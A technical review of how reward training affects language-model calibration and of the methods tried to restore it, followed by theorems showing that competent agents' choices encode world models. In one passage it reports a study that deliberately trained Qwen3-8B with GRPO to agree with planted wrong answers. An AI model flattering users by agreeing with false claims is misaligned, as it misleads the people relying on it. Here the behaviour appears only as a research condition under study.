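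A temperature can also lower the ECE without recovering much, by bringing the average confidence close to the average accuracy. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *BaseCal* by choosing a temperature on one set of factual questions and applying it to another, using four sets in all. On average, the ECE was 0.089 higher on the new set than on the set used to choose the temperature. The results in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* were better but uneven. For four models trained with RLHF or DPO, a temperature reduced the ECE by 42% to 60% on questions like those used to fit it, and by 12% to 74% on a separate science test. Kadavath and colleagues used the same temperature on all three evaluations, so adjusting separately to each evaluation's average accuracy can't explain their result.

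Training may also distort some probabilities more than others. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) fitted one temperature to general instruction data, which lowered the ECE of Llama 2 7B Chat on MMLU only from 0.298 to 0.270. They then added a small network that takes the model's internal activations as input and sets a separate temperature for each token. This lowered the ECE to 0.125, even though the network's training data was unrelated to the test. But the network is a full transformer layer, so it may itself have learned when the model tends to be wrong. For the 13-billion-parameter version on TriviaQA, one temperature lowered the ECE from 0.150 to 0.065, almost as far as the added network did (0.061).

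A harmful reward might leave damage that rescaling can't repair. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) used GRPO to reward Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers. Sahoo then applied matrix scaling, which fits 20 numbers for a four-option question and, unlike a temperature, can change the order of the options. This reduced the model's ECE on MMLU from 0.107 to 0.042, compared with 0.037 for a copy trained with ordinary SFT. Sahoo attributes the remaining difference to the reward. However, this is weak evidence of lasting damage, because the same correction left an ECE of 0.060 in the original Qwen3-8B, and the sycophancy training had not significantly worsened calibration in the first place (p = 0.41 against the SFT copy).

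### Asking for a confidence

A prompt can ask the model how confident it is, which adds instructions but no answers or weights. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) compared the confidence that five RLHF models stated with the share of ten samples that gave the most common answer, using TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and SciQ, a set of science exam questions. Prompts that asked for several guesses, each with a probability, often worked best. With four guesses, the ECE on SciQ fell from 0.256 to 0.065 for ChatGPT and from 0.219 to 0.056 for GPT-4.

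Stated confidence was hardly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Tian and colleagues measured this by the average accuracy as a model answers a growing share of the questions, starting with those it is most confident about. On SciQ, ChatGPT scored 0.752 with sampled confidence and 0.763 with stated confidence, and GPT-4 scored 0.820 and 0.815. The prompt mainly rescaled similar information so that confidence matched accuracy more closely. Rescaling the sampled confidence with a temperature worked less well, leaving ChatGPT's ECE at 0.180, probably because an answer that appears in all ten samples has a confidence of 100% at any temperature.

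The results for Llama 2 70B Chat were mixed. On TriviaQA, asking for four guesses cut its ECE from 0.151 to 0.069, but its score for separating right from wrong answers fell from 0.865 to 0.816. Its Brier score also worsened, from 0.156 to 0.182, even after a temperature correction. On TruthfulQA, stated confidence improved both ECE and separation.

Later tests have been less favourable. In Tan and colleagues' experiments with three newer instruction-tuned models, stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.287, compared with 0.370 for the output probabilities. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, tried ten prompts on four reasoning models. The best prompt overall had an ECE of 0.20 and an AUROC of only 0.65.

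Sampling drew much more information from reasoning models. When Zollo and colleagues compared a model's answer with 100 further samples, the share that agreed with it predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.85 for five Qwen3 models. So these models still gave different answers more often on questions they got wrong. A poor stated confidence shows only that the prompt failed to extract this information.

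A prompt can also ask for a whole distribution, such as how a population would answer a survey question. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compared two ways to predict distributions of human behaviour on nine tasks, asking for the distribution directly and building it from many separate answers. The stated distributions tended to be closer to the human ones. A model can therefore describe variation among people that its own samples don't reproduce. But it may be recalling facts about the population, which needn't involve the base model's probabilities for each answer.

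A related method, verbalized sampling, prompts a model for several candidate answers and their probabilities in a single response. *Sample What You Say* (2026) notes that researchers have tested it mainly on diversity and on distributions the model already has, such as frequencies in pretraining data. More varied answers may not occur in the right proportions. A model that assigns 10% probability to each of ten answers gives diverse answers, but it predicts people's choices poorly if they choose one of those answers 60% of the time.

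### Mapping hidden states back to the base model

The output probabilities come from the final hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers computed at each token. An output layer turns this list into a score for every possible next token. Training may have changed how the hidden state represents uncertainty without removing that information. Tan and colleagues tested this with a linear map.

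They first had the trained model answer a set of questions. Both the trained model and its base model then read the same questions and answers, and the researchers recorded the two final hidden states at every token. They fitted a matrix W and a vector v to make

W × (trained model's hidden state) + v

as close as possible to the base model's hidden state. For a new answer, they apply the map to the trained model's hidden states, pass the results through the base model's output layer, and average the probabilities of the answer's tokens. None of these steps uses the correct answers, and the trained model still writes its responses in the normal way.

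Tan and colleagues tested the map on instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Olmo 2 7B with five sets of questions. The map lowered the average ECE from 0.370 to 0.186. Running the full base model on the same answers gave 0.164, so the map achieved about 89% of the base model's improvement.

The developers of Olmo 2 released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. Comparing these checkpoints shows whether reinforcement learning made the information harder to recover. The table gives the ECE on TriviaQA.

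| Source of confidence | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | 0.163 | 0.196 | 0.212 |
| Stated confidence | 0.300 | 0.227 | 0.205 |
| Mapped hidden states | 0.058 | 0.027 | 0.031 |

The output probabilities became less reliable at every stage, but the mapped hidden states were about as well calibrated after RLVR as after DPO, and better calibrated than after SFT. Tan and colleagues conclude that post-training has not entirely removed the calibration information. The map also worked about as well on new sets of questions as on the set it was trained on, which supports their conclusion.

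The map adds far more information than a temperature does, since W alone contains about 17 million numbers for Llama 3.1 8B and the output layer comes from the base model. The map can't look up answers to questions outside its training data, but it may have learned which patterns in a hidden state go with difficult questions. A useful control would be to map an unrelated model's hidden states to the same base model. If that worked equally well, the map would be recovering general information about difficulty, which any competent model might have, rather than this base model's own probabilities.

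On TriviaQA, a temperature fitted to labelled answers had a better Brier score than the map for all three models, so the map may have done no more than correct the scale. On MMLU, the two methods gave Llama almost the same ECE (0.031 for the temperature and 0.034 for the map), but the map had a lower Brier score (0.150, compared with 0.202 for the temperature). Since calibration was nearly equal, the lower Brier score means that the map was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is evidence that it recovered something about individual questions.

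Recovering the base model's probabilities may also fail to restore good calibration. If a calibrated base model is right 60% of the time and training raises this to 75%, the old confidence would be 15 points too low on average. Zollo and colleagues found a more serious problem in reasoning models. When the base versions of five Qwen3 models scored the trained models' answers, the resulting confidence had an AUROC between 0.34 and 0.51, which is at or below chance. They suggest that long chains of reasoning are too unlike the text that the base models learned from.

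### Averaging weights with the base model

A more direct repair mixes the two models' weights. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, form a merged model whose weights are, in the simplest version,

λ × (trained weights) + (1 − λ) × (base weights)

At λ = 0.9, this interpolation undoes a tenth of every change post-training made. The main experiments interpolate along an arc instead of a straight line, but the idea is the same, and neither version needs further training.

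Instruction tuning had made the models' calibration much worse. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it raised the ECE of Gemma 3 12B from 0.02 to 0.53, while accuracy fell from 42.4% to 39.8%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the average confidence of Gemma models rose from around 40% to over 90%.

Small steps back towards the base model greatly improved calibration. For Llama 3.1 8B on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, undoing about a tenth of the change cut the ECE from 0.198 to 0.074 and raised accuracy slightly, from 50.7% to 51.0%. On GPQA, λ = 0.7 cut the ECE from 0.320 to 0.065 and raised accuracy from 29.1% to 33.0%, which was also above the base model's 31.5%. For the 12- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models, the best mixture beat the instruction-tuned model on MMLU-Pro by more than four points.

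Merging also improved scores on SimBench, which tests how well models predict the distribution of human responses. The best merged model scored 20.4, the trained model 18.2 and the base model 7.7. Since the merged model outscored the base model, it can't simply have reproduced the base model's probabilities.

These repairs show that a model can be both accurate and much better calibrated, but they don't show that the trained model had kept the missing information. The base weights contain everything the base model knew, and mixing in even 10% of them brings in billions of numbers from outside the trained model. Still, such a large improvement from a small step suggests that much of the overconfidence comes from how far training moved the weights. A model that had lost its uncertainty about individual questions would probably need a larger share of the base weights to restore it.

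*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) uses the base weights in another way, by putting some of the original layers back into the trained model. On open-ended questions, this produced the most diverse answers in all three model families tested while keeping precision high. This held even when every model received a verbalized sampling prompt, so the prompt alone had not brought out all the variety that the base layers could provide. Using the base weights can also have side effects, since toxicity increased when Hu and colleagues moved their merged models towards the base model.

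### Fine-tuning on labelled answers

Fine-tuning for calibration adds information about which answers are correct. *Restoring Calibration* fine-tuned four models, one aligned with RLHF and three with DPO, to minimize the log loss on the correct option in 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and two other sets. On 2,000 further questions from the same sources, the ECE fell from 14–20% to 2–7%, and accuracy rose slightly. The models also did about as well as before in comparisons of their ordinary responses, so the fine-tuning did not undo the preference training.

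Fine-tuning reduced the ECE on the separate science test from between 9% and 13% to between 2% and 7%. But a single temperature, fitted to the same 3,000 questions, did as well or better for two of the four models. For the other two, fine-tuning reduced the ECE to 2.3% and 4.2%, compared with 11.6% and 9.9% for the temperature, so it restored or taught something that adjusting the temperature did not.

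In a second version of the training, the models also learned to predict the text of the questions and were penalized for miscalibration. A Llama 3.1 model's accuracy rose from 62% to 83% on questions from the training sources, but only from 78% to 80% on the science test, so the large gain was mostly specific to the kind of material in the training data. Calibration could also improve because a model learns from the training data, as may have happened when Xie and colleagues at Amazon repaired a Qwen3 model with SFT. A successful repair of this kind therefore can't show what the trained model contained beforehand.

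Comparing how many labelled questions different models need to become calibrated would be more informative. If a reward-trained model needed 50 and a model that never had calibrated probabilities needed 5,000, the reward-trained model had probably kept most of the information needed for calibration.

### Calibrated answers and the full distribution of text

Most of these repairs correct the model's confidence in an answer, which is one number per question. This does not restore the probabilities that a text predictor has to give, at every position, to every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them.

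Suppose a base model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and training changes them to 0.97, 0.01 and 0.02. A temperature of about 6.1 returns the top answer to 0.5, but the other two become 0.24 and 0.26. Their order is still the reverse of the base model's, and no temperature can correct it. In the Shannon game, Li and colleagues found ranking errors of this kind in RLHF models, mostly among the less likely words.

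Longer text is also a problem, because temperature acts on one token at a time. Even if training only raises the probabilities of whole responses to a power and rescales them, applying the corresponding temperature to each token doesn't exactly reverse the change. Suppose a response starts with A or B, each with probability 0.5, and A has one possible ending while B has two equally likely ones. The three responses have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. If training squares and rescales these, they become ⅔, ⅙ and ⅙, so the first token is now A with probability ⅔. A temperature of 2 lowers this only to 0.59, not to the original 0.5.

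In experiments on reasoning models, changing the temperature restored little of the lost diversity in long outputs. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) tried 20 sampling settings on a model after 275 steps of RLVR and measured how much of the range of solutions its samples covered. Coverage had fallen from 0.337 at step 50 to between 0.108 and 0.138 at step 275 with a temperature of 0.7. The best setting, with a temperature of 2.0, raised it only to 0.194, and the model solved fewer problems on the first attempt at that setting, 23.8% compared with about 28%.

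*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar limit for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 120 problems from the AIME competition. At temperatures of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the trained model's pass@256 was 58.3%, 61.4% and 59.1%. A hybrid reached 67.5% by sampling from the base model where the two models agreed and using the trained model's top token where they disagreed. The extra solutions depended on the base model's probabilities, and none of the three temperatures made the trained model's probabilities an adequate substitute. The test covered only three temperatures, however, and other changes to the trained model's sampling might have done better.

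Further training on ordinary text hasn't answered this question either, since Li and colleagues' retrained RLHF models still predicted text worse than base models with the same extra training. Tan and colleagues' method could test it more directly. Their linear map produces a full set of next-token probabilities at every position, but they used it only to score the trained model's answers to questions. Someone could fit the map on one collection of human writing and measure its perplexity on another. If the trained model's mapped hidden states predicted the new text almost as well as the base model did, and an unrelated model's mapped hidden states didn't, much of the base model's distribution would still be present in the trained network. If the trained model's mapped hidden states predicted the text no better than its own output did, that would be evidence of loss, although a more complex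 decoder might still recover what a linear map can't.

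## What do the theorems say a competent agent must contain?

The repairs that restore a base model's probabilities concern text, but reward training gives an agent a direct reason to predict the results of its actions. Several recent theorems show that if an agent reaches enough different goals, its choices must depend so closely on how the environment works that someone who sees only those choices can work out the environment's probabilities.

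The idea that a competent agent must contain a model goes back to Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator is anything that keeps a system steady, as a thermostat does. Under several strong assumptions, Conant and Ashby proved that a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible has a deterministic policy, and they counted that policy as the model. But a policy that takes the same action in every state also qualifies as a model, even though it contains no information about how the environment behaves. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) adds that the original proof covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex". It proves a version for all good regulators, but that version allows the model to be trivial.

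*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves much more, because the model it recovers can predict what the environment will do next.

### The environment, the goals and the failure rate

The environment in the proof has a finite number of states and at least two actions. If the agent takes action a in state s, the probability that the next state is s′ doesn't depend on anything that happened earlier and doesn't change over time. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. In the proof, a set of estimates of these transition probabilities counts as a world model only if it comes with a limit on how wrong each estimate can be.

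The simplest goals are to reach one of a set of states, or take one of a set of actions, now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals chain such sub-goals in a fixed order, and a goal may offer several chains joined by "or". The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest chain. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that has to either fix a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The repair is a long chain of actions, each of which must have the right result. To choose well, the robot has to compare the chance that the whole repair succeeds with the chance of finding an engineer.

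The agent is a policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns a single action. Its failure rate δ compares it with the best possible agent:

agent's chance of reaching the goal ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance

This must hold for every goal of depth n or less. If the best agent would reach a goal half the time, an agent with a δ of 0.1 must reach it at least 45% of the time. The definition doesn't depend on the agent's architecture, its training or whether it plans.

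Theorem 1 states that the policy of such an agent determines an estimate of every transition probability p, with an error of at most

√[ 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

### How choices reveal a probability

The proof is a procedure for questioning the agent. Suppose that taking action a in state s leads to s′ with an unknown probability p, and call this outcome a success. The agent's goal is to take action a in state s N times and get either at most k successes or more than k, and its first action commits it to one of these two options.

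Because the goal has no deadline and the agent can always return to s for another try, its best chance of achieving the goal depends only on p. If X is the number of successes in N independent tries, this chance is P(X ≤ k) for one option and P(X > k) for the other.

When p = 0.3 and N = 100, the chance of at most 29 successes is 46.2% and the chance of more than 29 is 53.8%, so at k = 29 the best agent aims for more. At k = 30, the chances are 54.9% for at most 30 and 45.1% for more, so it aims for at most 30. Its choice switches at k = 30, and 30/100 recovers the probability of 0.3.

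An agent with a δ of 0.1 may pick the worse option only if its chance of success is at least 90% of the better option's. The ratio is 0.86 at k = 29 and 0.82 at k = 30, so this agent also has to switch at exactly 30. With a δ of 0.5, the switch could come anywhere from 28 to 32.

To get a bound for every case, let k* be the first k at which the agent aims for at most k successes. Its choices at k* and at k* − 1 imply that

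P(X ≤ k*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) and P(X ≥ k*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ)

For a δ of 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.474, so k* can't be far out in either tail of the distribution. By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, the chance that X lies t or more standard deviations to one side of its mean is at most 1/(1 + t²). Together these give t² ≤ 1/(1 − δ). The mean is Np and the standard deviation is √(Np(1 − p)), so after dividing by N, the error of the estimate k*/N is at most

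√[ p(1 − p) / (N(1 − δ)) ]

In the example this is 0.048, or about five successes in a hundred. Each try uses two sub-goals (take action a in state s, then get the required outcome) and the opening choice uses one, so N tries need a depth of 2N + 1. Substituting this gives the bound in Theorem 1. A depth of 100 allows only 49 complete tries, so the switch comes near 15 and the bound is about 0.07.

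For any failure rate δ below 1, the bound shrinks as the number of tries grows. With a δ of 0.9, it is 0.145 for 100 tries and 0.0145 for 10,000. Even an agent that achieved very long goals only a tenth as often as the best agent would therefore have to encode an accurate model.

The procedure reads only the agent's first action for each goal and never runs the agent in the environment. If the agent's choices switch only once, a binary search finds the switch for 100 tries in about seven questions. Each answer is a single action, and only comparing answers across values of k reveals the probability of 0.3.

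The agent needs to be competent at many goals because a policy for a single goal can carry too little information to specify the environment. With 20 states and 5 actions, a single-goal policy that depends only on the current state is one of 5²⁰ possibilities, so it can carry at most about 46 bits, far too few to specify 2,000 transition probabilities. But the agent doesn't need to be competent at every goal of depth n, because for each transition the proof uses only the either-or goals with different values of k.

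### Rare events and one-step goals

The guarantee is weak for transitions that rarely happen. If p is 0.001, the bound for 100 tries and a δ of 0.1 is 0.0033, which is small in absolute terms but more than three times p. An agent that treats this transition as impossible would always aim for at most k successes. With 100 tries that is the right choice, because the chance of zero successes is already 90%. The agent's mistake first leads it to a worse choice at 693 tries, when at least one success becomes more likely than none. A competent agent can therefore have a good model of ordinary events and no model of a rare accident, unless its goals are long enough for the accident to change which choice is best.

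Theorem 1 also gives no useful bound for goals of depth 1, and Richens and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that no other method would give one either. They consider an agent whose only goals are to reach one of a given set of states at the next step. The agent needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely it is. It would make the same choice between two actions whether their success rates were 90% and 20% or 51% and 50%.

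The proof uses environments in which all actions have the same effect. Every choice is then optimal whatever the transition probabilities are, so an optimal policy is consistent with any value from 0 to 1 for any single transition. The agent's choices may still reveal something about how the actions rank, since the action it chooses for a target can't be worse than the others for that target. But even a perfect one-step agent doesn't have to encode the probabilities themselves.

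### Recovering a model from imperfect agents

Richens and colleagues tested the recovery of world models in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents for each amount of random exploration, from 500 to 10,000 steps.

The procedure used was simpler than the one in the proof. The agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. If the chance of success, p, is 0.3, the chance of two successes in a row is 9%, of three successes 2.7%, and of ten failures 2.8%. A perfect agent therefore prefers two successes to ten failures, but prefers ten failures to three successes. These two choices place p between 0.245 and 0.302, and longer runs narrow the range.

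Every agent failed completely on some goals, so its worst-case δ was 1 and Theorem 1 guaranteed nothing about it. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities fairly well. With goals of depth up to 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for agents with 10,000.

Longer goals reduced the error only up to a point. For the most experienced agents, the average error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.034 at depth 50, but only to 0.031 at depth 600. The remaining error probably comes from the agents' own limited knowledge. An agent that spreads 10,000 steps evenly over 100 state-action pairs tries each pair 100 times, so its estimate of a probability of 0.2 will be off by about 0.03 on average.

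The agents in this experiment planned with an explicit model that they had learned from their exploration. The recovery procedure used only the policy, not that model, so the experiment is a fair test of the procedure. It isn't evidence that agents trained without an explicit model develop one. So far, only the theorem supports that claim.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) helps explain why recovery can work despite complete failures. It assumes only that the failure rate is low on average over the test goals. Suppose one option would succeed 75% of the time and the other 25%. Always choosing the worse one gives a failure rate of 67%, so an agent with a failure rate of 10% on this goal can choose it at most 15% of the time. If the options are at 51% and 49%, always choosing the worse one gives a failure rate of only 4%. An agent with a low failure rate can therefore choose wrongly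 often only near the switch, where mistakes do little harm to the estimate. Nayebi proves a bound on the average error of the recovered model. One part of the bound shrinks as the number of tries grows, but another is proportional to the average failure rate and remains however long the goals are.

### Agents that choose at random

Theorem 1 assumes that the agent always takes the same action in the same situation, but language models and many other reward-trained agents sample their actions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that sample. The procedure now searches for the k at which the agent switches from favouring "more than k" to favouring "at most k".

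A random agent reveals less about the environment than a deterministic one. In the example with p = 0.3, 100 tries and a δ of 0.1, a deterministic agent must switch at exactly k = 30. A random agent must favour "more than k" up to k = 28 and "at most k" from k = 31, but at 29 and 30 it may favour either, because the two options are so close that mixing them barely reduces its performance. Cifuentes's general bound on the error is 0.074 here, compared with 0.048 for a deterministic agent.

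The extension also requires δ to be below one half. An agent that chooses between the two options by tossing a fair coin reaches the goal exactly half the time, whatever p and k are. Because the best possible chance is at most 100%, this agent's failure rate is at most 50%, yet its choices reveal nothing. A deterministic agent cannot hedge this way. The restriction on δ comes from using goals that offer two options, and other goals might avoid it.

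Cifuentes also narrows the range of goals at which the agent must be competent. The either-or goals in the original proof combine a huge number of chains, because 30 successes in 100 tries can come in many different orders. Cifuentes shows that goals with two chains are enough, by comparing runs of successes and failures as Richens and colleagues did in their experiment. For deterministic agents with δ below one half, the error shrinks in proportion to log n/n, faster than in Theorem 1.

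These goals are very hard to achieve. With p at 0.3, the chance of 100 failures in a row is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. An agent can still have a low failure rate, because δ compares it with the best possible agent. But a researcher would have to calculate that rate from the agent's choices and the true probabilities, because successes would be too rare to measure it by watching the agent try. The original goals are easier to test because one of the two options always has at least a 50% chance of success.

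### Agents that can't see everything

Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent must know if it can't see the full state of its environment. Cifuentes proves that the result for random policies still holds, even if all states look the same to the agent. This is possible because the goals have no deadline, so an agent that moves at random will eventually make all the required tries without knowing where it is. It needs knowledge only for its first decision, between at most k successes and more than k.

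The result depends on stating the goals in terms of the true states, so an agent may reach a goal without being able to tell. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, and all states looked the same, the best policy would not depend on the transition probabilities. Cifuentes also notes that a time limit might make the result false, because moving at random would no longer be good enough.

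Nayebi asks instead what such an agent must be able to predict about its future observations. In the simplest test, the agent bets on whether some event will follow a given series of actions. The best bet is the same whether the event has a probability of 60% or 90%. Even perfect bets of this kind don't generally determine the probabilities. Nayebi proves this by constructing two environments in which the best bets are all the same but some of the probabilities differ.

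The probabilities become recoverable if the agent chooses between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. An agent that prefers the event to a 70% lottery but not to an 80% one must treat the event's probability as between 70% and 80%. Varying the penalty for a wrong answer does the same job for a model that may abstain. With K evenly spaced lotteries, the average squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most

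2 × (average failure rate) + 1/(4K²)

For a perfect agent and ten lotteries, this is 0.0025, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.05. An average failure rate of 1% raises the typical error to as much as 0.15.

Nayebi also proves that such agents need memory. Suppose an agent stands before a closed door that it earlier saw someone either lock or unlock. Its current observation is the same in both cases, but the best bet on whether the door will open differs. If its memory doesn't distinguish the two histories, it must bet the same way in both and will do badly in at least one. The argument applies only to differences that affect the agent's goals, since it can ignore any others without performing worse.

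### Competence in some places and not others

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that no imperfect agent can keep a low failure rate across all goals at every depth if it is deterministic and its actions depend only on the current state and the goal. Suppose the agent reaches some goal 95% as often as the best agent. A longer goal can require it to reach that goal 14 times, returning to the start each time. It then succeeds at most 0.95¹⁴, or 49%, as often as the best agent, so its failure rate on the longer goal is above one half.

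This weakens the claim that an agent with a high failure rate must have an accurate model if its goals are long enough, though it doesn't contradict Theorem 1, which fixes the depth in advance. For this kind of agent, 1 − δ over all goals eventually falls exponentially with depth while n grows only linearly, so the bound gets looser. The agent might still do well on the particular goals that the proof uses.

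Lu and colleagues therefore examine one transition at a time. They ask the agent to choose between exactly r successes in N tries and exactly r + 1. The second is more likely if p is greater than (r + 1)/(N + 1), so the agent's choices again locate p. In the example with 100 tries, a perfect agent prefers 30 successes to 29 and also prefers 30 to 31, which places p between 0.297 and 0.307. If the agent's failure rate on these goals is at most δ, and δ is below one half, the error is at most

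1 / [2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δp(1 − p)/(1 − 2δ)

When p is 0.3 and δ is 0.01, this bound is 0.007, compared with 0.046 for the older bound by Richens and colleagues. When δ is 0.1, it is 0.032, compared with 0.048. But the last term doesn't shrink with more tries, so when δ is 0.1, the older bound is tighter beyond about 290 tries.

The method certifies a transition only if the true probability lies in the range implied by the agent's choices, so whoever applies it must already know that probability or have a good estimate from a simulator or past records. It is useful for auditing which parts of a known environment an agent models well, but it can't be used to find the probabilities of an unknown one.

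Lu and colleagues demonstrated the method with an agent that used an incomplete model to plan routes through a maze with 625 positions. When they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door by nearly the shortest route. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, the agent often got stuck in loops. They chose the positions to show this contrast, so the demonstration doesn't measure how often certification would predict success in ordinary tasks.

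Outside the certified transitions, an agent's behaviour reveals little about what it has learned. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent performs badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same actions would be competent, so an observer who sees only the actions can't tell whether the agent has the wrong model or plans badly with the right one. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) also proves a partial result, for agents that carry out intentions expressed in language.

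### Encoding a model and using it

Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. They make no claim about what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

An agent could use a lookup table that stores the correct first action for each of the 101 values of k from 0 to 100. Anyone could read the probability of 0.3 from the place where the entries change, but nothing in the agent would represent that number or calculate with it. For all 2,000 transitions in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the table would need about 200,000 entries, which a large neural network could easily store. The table satisfies the theorem because its entries could all be right only if whoever or whatever filled it in had information about the transition probabilities. In much larger environments, a compact model that produces the answers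 when needed would be more efficient than a table and therefore more plausible, but the proof doesn't establish this.

The recovered model may also contain less than the agent has learned. An agent with an accurate model could still choose badly because it makes planning mistakes, and the procedure would then recover the wrong probabilities. Richens and colleagues note that probes of the agent's internal activations might succeed in such a case. They also offer a second reading of their theorem, which assumes that the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model, whether or not that model is true. Under this assumption, the same procedure recovers the agent's model instead of the environment's probabilities. But this reading assumes that the agent has a model, which is what the original theorem is meant to prove.

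Even a perfect set of transition probabilities leaves some questions about cause and effect unanswered. Suppose a machine breaks half the time after action a and half the time after action b. The transition probabilities can't tell us whether a machine that broke after a would have survived b, because they are the same whether one hidden fault might break it under both actions or each action might expose a different fault. Nayebi proves that competence at the test goals doesn't in general settle such questions. An agent can therefore reach its goals as well as possible and still be unable to work out what would have happened if it had acted differently.

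## Can an agent with near-certain outputs still contain a probabilistic model of the world?

Suppose a bettor believes a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and wins a dollar for each correct call and loses a dollar for each wrong one. Calling heads every time earns 40 cents a toss on average, more than any mixture of heads and tails, so the bettor always calls heads. The calls have zero entropy, even though the bettor is far from certain of the outcome.

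Varying the payoffs can reveal the bettor's belief. Suppose the bettor can choose between a free ticket that pays $1 if the coin lands heads and one that pays $t if it lands tails. The heads ticket is worth 70 cents and the tails ticket 0.3t dollars, so the bettor takes heads while t is below 2.33 and tails once it is higher. Someone who sees the switch can calculate the bettor's probability of heads, which is t/(1 + t) = 0.70 at that point, even though the bettor never hesitated over any single choice.

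A second bettor, who thinks the coin lands heads 90% of the time, makes the same bets at even odds, so an observer who sees only those bets cannot tell the two bettors apart. They bet differently only when the tails ticket pays between $2.33 and $9.

### How long goals replace the odds

The agent in the theorem by Richens and colleagues either reaches a goal or fails, with no payout to vary. But a longer goal is harder to reach, which has the same effect as worse odds. The bettor could likewise choose between predicting that the next toss will be tails and predicting that the next k tosses will all be heads. For the bettor who believes heads has a 70% chance, tails has a 30% chance. Two heads in a row have a 49% chance, three have 34% and four have 24%, so this bettor backs heads up to k = 3 and then switches to tails. The switch implies a belief in heads between 68.2% and 72.4%. The bettor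 who believes heads has a 90% chance keeps backing heads up to k = 21. The original proof also varies k instead of a payout, but its agent aims for either at most k successes or more than k.

One-step goals don't allow this adjustment because they only rank the actions. With them, we can estimate a probability only by comparing it with a known chance, as in Nayebi's lotteries.

Much of the reward training of language models resembles betting at even odds. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) classes preference-based fine-tuning as a degenerate, single-step decision process. RLVR on exam questions is similar if we treat the whole response as one action. When a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the model needs to find the answer most likely to be right, but estimating whether that likelihood is 60% or 90% doesn't increase the reward.

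### Why low entropy doesn't rule out a world model

The original theorem assumes a deterministic agent, which chooses each action with probability 1. The entropy of its choices is therefore zero, but the theorem still applies, and its conclusion is that the policy encodes the environment's probabilities. So near-certain outputs alone are not evidence that an agent lacks a world model. The theorem also doesn't assume or imply calibrated token probabilities. It recovers the environment's probabilities by comparing the agent's choices across goals, while the probability of each action stays at 0 or 1 and doesn't match any frequency in the environment.

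Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the relation between acting and predicting as a product:

p(action, next observation | history, goal) = p(action | history, goal) × p(next observation | history, action, goal)

An agent's policy gives the probability of each action, and its prediction gives the probability of the next observation given that action. The total entropy is the sum of the policy's entropy and the prediction's, so one can be zero while the other is large. For the bettor at even odds, the call has an entropy of 0 bits and the toss 0.88 bits. A language model can represent both with the same network because actions and observations are both sequences of tokens. In principle, training can sharpen the policy without changing the prediction, but experiments are needed to determine whether this is possible when the two share weights.

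An agent's choices can be more informative about its environment when their entropy is low. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, imagine an observer who initially treats every possible set of transition probabilities as equally likely, then learns which deterministic policy is optimal for one reward function. If the environment has n states and m actions, and the policy depends only on the current state, the observer gains exactly n log₂ m bits about the environment.

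The proof relies on relabelling actions. Swapping the effects of two actions in some state turns an environment in which one policy is best into one in which another is best. Each of the mⁿ policies is therefore best in an equal share of the possible environments, and ties are too rare to affect the calculation. The information gained is also the most that such a policy could carry, which is 46 bits in the earlier example with 20 states and 5 actions.

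An observer learns nothing about the environment from an agent that acts at random. The information an action carries about the environment is its entropy across environments minus its entropy within one environment. For a deterministic agent, the second term is zero. A fall in entropy reduces this information when the agent starts to act the same way in every situation, such as by always clicking the first link on a page. If a model is certain of its answer in each situation but its answers differ between situations, they may still carry a great deal of information.

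Cifuentes suggests by analogy that randomness can also substitute for understanding. A simple randomized test can check whether a number is prime using elementary arithmetic, whereas the fast deterministic test depends on deeper theory.

### Decisions that reveal more than stated probabilities

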